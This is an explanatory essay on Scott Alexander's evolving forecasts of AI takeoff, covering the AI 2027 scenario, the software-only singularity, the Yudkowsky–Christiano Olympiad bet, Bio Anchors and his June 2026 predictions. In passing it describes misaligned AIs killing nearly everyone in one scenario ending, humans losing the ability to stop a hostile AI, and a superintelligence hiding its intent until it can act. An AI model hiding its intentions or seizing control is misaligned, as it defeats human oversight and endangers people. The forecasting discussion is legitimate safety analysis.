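Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, helped with the July 2023 post. He left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to his 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like", which Alexander thought had turned out remarkably accurate. The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It describes several years of AI development at an imaginary American company called OpenBrain, covering 2027 month by month. OpenBrain's AIs take over more of its research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and misaligned AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down long enough to make its AIs safe.

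Alexander had volunteered part-time since October 2024. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he disclaimed credit for the forecast and for most of the writing. Eli Lifland, another co-author, told Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but rewrote several drafts, including the last. Lifland added that Alexander was probably a very large part of the project's success. The scenario is therefore poor evidence of Alexander's own views. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* is better evidence, since he speaks only for himself there and sometimes disagrees with the team.

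### The software-only singularity

In *My Takeaways*, Alexander starts from two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. A shortage of computing power slows the improvement of AI, and the time needed to build factories and satisfy regulators slows AI's effect on the economy. If both matter, takeoff lasts decades, as AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to get smarter again.

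AI 2027 rejects the first bottleneck. About half of recent AI progress has come from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. If that half went ten times as fast and the supply of computation stopped growing, overall progress would still be five times as fast as before. AIs that improve algorithms could therefore produce better AIs without waiting for a new factory, a scenario called a software-only singularity.

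In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide takeoff into milestones. For each one, they estimate how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress and how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more chips.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Human-only time to the next milestone | Date in the "race" ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 |
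| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all of AI research | 25 times | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | December 2027 |

In the second step, 19 years of human work would take about nine months at a constant 25 times normal speed. But the speed-up rises towards 250 as the AIs improve, so the simulated time is only about four months. With the other steps included, the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year. The authors' 80% range for superintelligence, with the superhuman coder fixed at March 2027, runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

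Sceptics of the claim about algorithms reply that researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments use computation. Smarter researchers might learn more from each experiment, but the sceptics argue that this helps only after AI has overtaken human researchers, so it can't explain how AI overtook them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept much of this. Their superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold but research only fivefold, because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The fivefold gain comes from using the same chips better. A company can give all its computing power to its most promising project for a while, since the code for the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends. It can also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing experiments early and favor research that needs smaller experiments.

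For the superhuman AI researcher, they estimate that someone with a thirtieth of the usual computation would work at about 22% of the usual pace. An AI that works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the computation for each hour of its own time, so progress speeds up by 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making all of them as good as the company's best multiplies it by 2.5. Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, so the authors roughly halve the total, to about 25. Because computation is scarce, 900 times as much labour makes progress only about 25 times as fast, but that is still enough for a fast takeoff.

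The evidence for these numbers is thin. The estimate about computation comes partly from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, and the one about the best researchers from eight of the authors' acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another method gave a speed-up of 417, which the authors thought too high. If every speed-up were a fifth as large, the takeoff would last about five years. *AI 2027* itself says its 2027 events could plausibly happen five times slower or faster. The date of the first milestone is a separate estimate, which the AI Futures Project later pushed back by about three to five years in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

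In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a related objection with Kokotajlo and Alexander. He argued that a lack of researchers is probably not what limits AI companies, since he had heard that only 20 or 30 people work on a lab's core training methods, and companies don't hire every available mathematician. Kokotajlo agreed that extra researchers soon add very little. He expected the acceleration to come from faster thinking and better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Alexander suggested treating the forecast as a date like 2070 or 2100, but with the last 50 to 70 years of progress happening in a single year.

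### Alexander's doubts

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and also expected automation to go slower than in the story.

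Alexander's main disagreement with the AI 2027 team was about what happens after superintelligence exists. The fastest industrial conversion the team could find was in the Second World War, when the American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run. Three years later it was making a bomber an hour. In AI 2027, superintelligences convert factories to robot production about three times as fast, and after a year they produce a million robots a month. Alexander defended this estimate on Patel's podcast, pointing out that OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies combined, excluding Tesla, so it could buy the factories. But in *My Takeaways* Alexander admitted being sceptical of the one-year figure, though with only "vague heuristics" to set against the team's research. Patel guessed that it would take closer to ten years for robots to run an economy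 that could survive without people.

### Gradual progress without much warning

In 2022 Alexander expected gradual progress to give governments time to get involved. After working on AI 2027, he thought that if AI advanced as fast as the scenario described, there would be no time for a popular campaign or safety legislation. Under the heading "Ten people on the inside", he wrote that safety would depend on a company's leaders, its alignment researchers and the willingness of other employees to object. For that reason he opposed campaigns to persuade safety-minded people to leave AI companies, though he had not checked this idea with experts. He also wanted companies to publish their arguments that a system is safe, so that hundreds of people could examine their plans instead of tens.

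In the scenario, the American government learns about OpenBrain's AIs early in 2027, and officials later sit on the committee that decides whether to slow down. But very few people know enough to influence the decision, and they have only months. Alexander's 2022 argument had treated gradual progress as if it came with time to respond, but in AI 2027 progress is gradual and there is still little time.

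Alexander did not say in *My Takeaways* which side of the 2022 debate the scenario supports. It partly fits both. The technology develops continuously, as Christiano expected: AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027, and faster again with each new system. The economy is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. By the end of 2026 share prices have risen 30% in a year and junior programmers are struggling to find work, but world output has not come close to doubling. A year later, superintelligences exist in a world that Alexander calls "otherwise unchanged". Yudkowsky had mainly blamed regulation for such a gap, but in the scenario it arises because research inside a data centre can finish before anyone has time to build factories.

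Christiano's own criterion can, oddly, classify a takeoff as slow even when superintelligence comes before nearly all the growth. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year in 2026 and 2027, then by 50% a year in 2028 and 2029. It more than doubles over those four years without doubling in any one of them, so the takeoff counts as slow. If output instead doubles in 2028, the takeoff counts as fast. The classification depends on how quickly robots spread, the part of the scenario that Alexander doubted.

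Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, responded in detail in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, speaking only for himself. He agreed that self-improvement is the central danger and that humans will probably lose control, which in his single most likely timeline happens mostly in 2028. Although MIRI is the institution most associated with sudden takeoff, Harms expected slightly slower progress than the scenario describes, with more bottlenecks. For example, coordinating huge numbers of AI workers might take more and more computation. He found only the "race" ending realistic. He also thought that nobody associated with AI 2027, except perhaps Nikola Jurkovic, expected events to move as fast as in the story. Jurkovic replied on LessWrong that the story was faster than Jurkovic expected too, and gave a median for AGI in the second half of 2028.

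Harms also disagreed about secrecy. He expected companies to keep releasing their models because they need investors and staff, so the public would see more of what was coming. But he doubted this would help much, because he predicted that most people would find reasons to think AI would never be good or would change nothing, and that those in power would learn to ignore ambiguous alarms. If he is right, a longer takeoff would not by itself produce the response Alexander had hoped for in 2022.

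Thomas Larsen, another co-author of AI 2027, later argued that people should stop relying on the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. He considered Christiano's criterion arbitrary and saw no reason to study the worlds that meet it separately from those that don't. He also thought the terms carry unstated assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff means people will wake up to the danger, or that alignment will be easier. He preferred to forecast the dates of milestones, such as the automation of coding or of the whole economy, and the time between them. One reader agreed that the names were bad, but replied that whether progress is smooth or sudden had been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years, and that a debate about dates would miss that question.

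## What Alexander has concluded from events since mid-2025

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six hard problems. In 2022 Alexander told readers to "update a little towards Eliezer" if an AI won a gold medal there "before 2025". Yudkowsky and Christiano's own bet, which staked credibility rather than money, also covered the 2025 contest. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI would reach gold, under the contest's time limits, in any contest from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano separately gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

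AI systems from two companies reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Contest officials gave its answers 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose answers three former medallists had graded. DeepMind had earned a silver-level score the year before, but its systems took two to three days, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first.

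Christiano had set out his conditions for conceding in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Only fully correct answers would count. The company had to choose its software, hardware and settings before seeing the problems, and could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. The IMO confirmed DeepMind's answers but did not examine how the system produced them, so the only evidence that the companies met the conditions on setup and attempts is their own statements. Christiano had said he would give companies the benefit of the doubt if they made the attempt within a week of the contest. According to a later comment under his original post, he confirmed that the market should resolve "yes".

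Yudkowsky therefore won on the agreed terms, though the result came too late for Alexander's version of them. Neither system solved the sixth problem, so Christiano's more confident prediction held. Because of this, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025).

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so the medal doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and someone who had favoured Christiano by three to one would still favour him by three to two. Christiano thought it would be reasonable to move less, because neither of them had considered the question very carefully. He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or somewhat less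 if AI still failed on the hardest problems.

The contest was a poor test of the wider dispute, because Christiano expected smooth progress in crowded fields with heavy investment, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving. The 2025 problems were also unusual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by the coach of the American team to show that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Only one other contest since 2000 had contained so many problems of easy or medium difficulty. The main advance was in reliability, since each system had a single submission and made no logical errors in the five proofs. Gold came earlier than Christiano had expected, but it was a small step from what AI could do a few months before. It is therefore better evidence for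 an early date than for a sudden jump, and updating "a little" seems about right.

Alexander returned to the question of sudden jumps in September 2025, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The book's illustrative story depends on a new technique called parallel scaling. Alexander called this a deus ex machina and doubted that anything like it existed. One reader replied that it only stood for the kind of discovery that could come at any moment, as step-by-step reasoning in language models had. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against another critic, the story deliberately features AIs that cannot improve themselves much, to show that the book's argument does not require an intelligence explosion. If so, someone could reject Yudkowsky's view of takeoff and still accept the book's conclusion.

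### Bio Anchors after six years

Yudkowsky's attack on Bio Anchors, which Alexander re-examined in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, also centered on the role of new ideas. Cotra based her forecast on FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 of them. Cotra estimated how quickly developers would get access to more, how quickly better algorithms would make each one more useful, and how many it would take to train AGI.

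The last number was the hardest to estimate, so she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Some used the computation in a human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead an AI would have to plan. Another used the total computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. AGI would arrive when the growing supply of computation met the requirement, and her median date was 2053.

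In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's later version of the model with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra's version.

| Growth per year | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

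The figure of 2.8 follows from the other two in its column. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Covering that distance takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the model predicted AGI in 2030.

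Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved about every 16 months. Alexander blames the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and a hard one.

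That explains only part of the error. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 70% a year, but Cotra used 30%. She lowered the rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a general system that nobody has built yet. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and the observed 200%, and the AlexNet data for the rest.

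Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had noticed a related weakness. Cotra used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress, which made the model too confident. It gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026.

Alexander's verdict on the dispute was split. By February 2026, he had not seen the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Cotra had mostly been right that progress would be smooth and measurable. Measures of AI had mostly followed predictable trend lines, with one relevant bend around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on each answer (test-time compute).

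But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, because people would find another method if deep learning did not produce it sooner. Alexander thought events had supported this reasoning, though through deep learning and not the new paradigm Yudkowsky had stressed. They support Yudkowsky's view of takeoff less, since AI can arrive early through gradual progress.

One LessWrong commenter rejected the split and said Yudkowsky had won the whole argument, because test-time compute was exactly the kind of change he had meant. Each earlier generation of GPT models had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much as GPT-4, so much of the recent progress had come from something that Cotra's model did not measure. Another commenter replied that test-time compute had provided perhaps two years of progress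 at almost no cost, but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. This commenter thought it a minor correction compared with the many orders of magnitude gained from larger training runs.

The reply also attacked the anchors. Alexander had found that the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours or days ahead. The critic compared this to an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens. Even if those cancel out, nobody should trust the economist's other numbers. This is a good reason to distrust the method, but it does not explain the late date, because correcting the growth rates alone moves the forecast to 2030. The critic is right that Yudkowsky was more accurate, but Yudkowsky had an easier task, since "before the 2050s" covers many possible dates.

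The corrected forecast is weaker support for Cotra's method than it may appear. AGI had not arrived by February 2026, so Alexander could only compare 2030 with current opinion, and in 2023 he had warned that forecasters can adjust a model until it agrees with the people around them. One of the remaining inputs also looks doubtful. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet even at Cotra's own rate of improvement, 30% a year, algorithms become about 190 times as efficient in twenty years. Alexander had not heard the objection before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

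### The forecasts of June 2026

In June 2026, Alexander published his own numbers in *My AI Opinions* after someone misrepresented his views. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| From AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
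| From AGI to AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs (the diffusion gap) | under 3 years | under 10 years | – |
| From AGI to AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |
| From AGI to the point where humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

He gave no 75% figure for the diffusion gap, because by then other changes would have made the idea obsolete. All the numbers assume no nuclear war, similar catastrophe or international pause in AI research. Assuming no pause matters a lot, since Alexander gives a 40% chance to a well-designed American–Chinese pause before the point of no return. He thinks a good one could gain 20 to 50 years.

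Alexander's case for the AGI date is that AI is already clever enough for most office work but gets confused, makes things up and has trouble acting independently. He relies partly on measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems, which show rapid growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete. He calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, since nobody knows what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power for it to use. Progress "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical." He had argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky needed specific evidence to predict a sudden break from gradual progress, but by 2026 he was treating the future course of progress as unknown.

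To estimate how long diffusion would take, he started from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to used in most jobs. AI had spread faster so far, so he halved the figure. AGI could shorten the wait further by doing the work of the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire. Regulation could lengthen it, and accounts for almost all of his probability of a gap longer than ten years. However, regulation had delayed self-driving taxis by only about five years.

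Alexander concludes that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. This is close to what Yudkowsky said in 2021 about self-driving cars and vaccines, and the slow adoption Alexander expects has partly the same cause. But Alexander expects more economic change than Yudkowsky, who expected almost none before the end.

Adding 10 years to 2034 does not give Alexander's median date for AI doing half of knowledge work, because the medians of successive waits cannot simply be added. If two independent waits follow one another and each is equally likely to last 1, 4 or 30 years, each has a median of 4 years, but their total has a median of 31, because one long wait is enough to delay everything. Alexander's waits are not independent either, since fast self-improvement would shorten several of them at once. The event with the shorter median also may not usually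 come first. For example, there could be three equally likely futures in which superhuman AI takes 4, 12 and 1 years to arrive and diffusion takes 3, 10 and 11. The medians are 4 and 10, but superhuman AI comes first in only one of the three. Alexander may well believe that superhuman AI will usually come first, but this does not follow from the medians alone.

He also described the course of events he considered most likely. In his scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, three years before his median date, and spreads until AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. Around the same time, AI that could advance technology by a century in a year appears in laboratories and, soon after, outside them. Explosive economic growth then starts before 2040 and continues for a few years after. In roughly the same period, humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI.

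Whether this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion depends on growth rates that Alexander does not give. If output grows by 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years and then doubles in one, the takeoff is slow, because output has already grown 2.2-fold over the first four years. If growth stays at 8% until the year of the doubling, the takeoff is fast. Automating half of all jobs may not be enough to meet the criterion for a slow takeoff. Suppose the displaced workers all move into the jobs that AI cannot do, and the work done by AI and the work done by people each depend on the other. Output then doubles at most. Over seven years, that adds about 10 percentage points to annual growth, well short of the 19% a year needed to double output in four years.

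In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano had offered Yudkowsky a milder test, four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and gave it a 25% chance. Alexander's scenario would probably meet this test, since output has to rise by only 46% over the four years. The scenario is closer to Christiano's view in what people would notice, because AI transforms ordinary work for several years before anyone loses the ability to stop it.

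Alexander gave a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, there would be a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or Covid in March 2020 did. There may be no warning shot if people are slow to put AI in charge of dangerous systems, because AI could then become superintelligent in a laboratory first and be clever enough not to act too early.

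Alexander says he has not changed his mind since AI 2027. He pointed back to his April 2025 estimate of a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario. His 25% chance of AGI by 2027 looks consistent with that, but AI 2027 also has superintelligence by the end of that year. He gave only a 25% chance that getting from AGI to superhuman AI, a weaker milestone than superintelligence, would take less than a year. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. They are surely linked through self-improvement, so the chance is higher, but 20% would require a very strong link. His median of 2034 is also at the late end of the range he gave in 2025, though the milestones differ.

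His answer was about dates, but his view on policy had changed. In 2025 he thought that a takeoff as fast as the scenario's would leave no time for a popular campaign, but by June 2026 he was "nervously but committedly" supporting activism for a pause. He still worried that activism could produce a badly designed agreement or turn campaigners against the most safety-conscious companies.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

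Alexander wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, but preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He gave three reasons: he tended to agree with Lifland in conversation, he could not fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power would not slow algorithmic progress, and he wanted to stay nearer to outside opinion for what he called "cowardly" reasons.

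After pushing its forecasts back in 2025, the project moved them earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was METR's data, which led Kokotajlo to estimate that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also reduced his estimate of how long those tasks must be before AI can replace the engineers, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Events were running at about 65% of the speed in AI 2027.

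Kokotajlo also cited the growing use of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, and the company's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Yudkowsky and Christiano had not settled in 2021 whether AI would attract enormous investment. Yudkowsky doubted it, because he thought regulation would hold down profits. Regulation had not prevented very rapid revenue growth, at least in software. That favours Christiano, though it does not show the trillions of dollars of investment that he expected.

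Some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner than the AI Futures Project did. Kokotajlo gave their predictions only a little weight, since many other researchers expected it later. There was less evidence that recursive self-improvement was already moving fast, and Alexander had written in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that it had barely begun to have effects. Christiano expected a slow start, but Yudkowsky's view also allowed for one, so this does little to show which of them is right.

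The April update changed the expected date of takeoff more than its expected speed. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier, roughly as far as their medians for automated coding, so the gap each expects between the two milestones stayed about the same.
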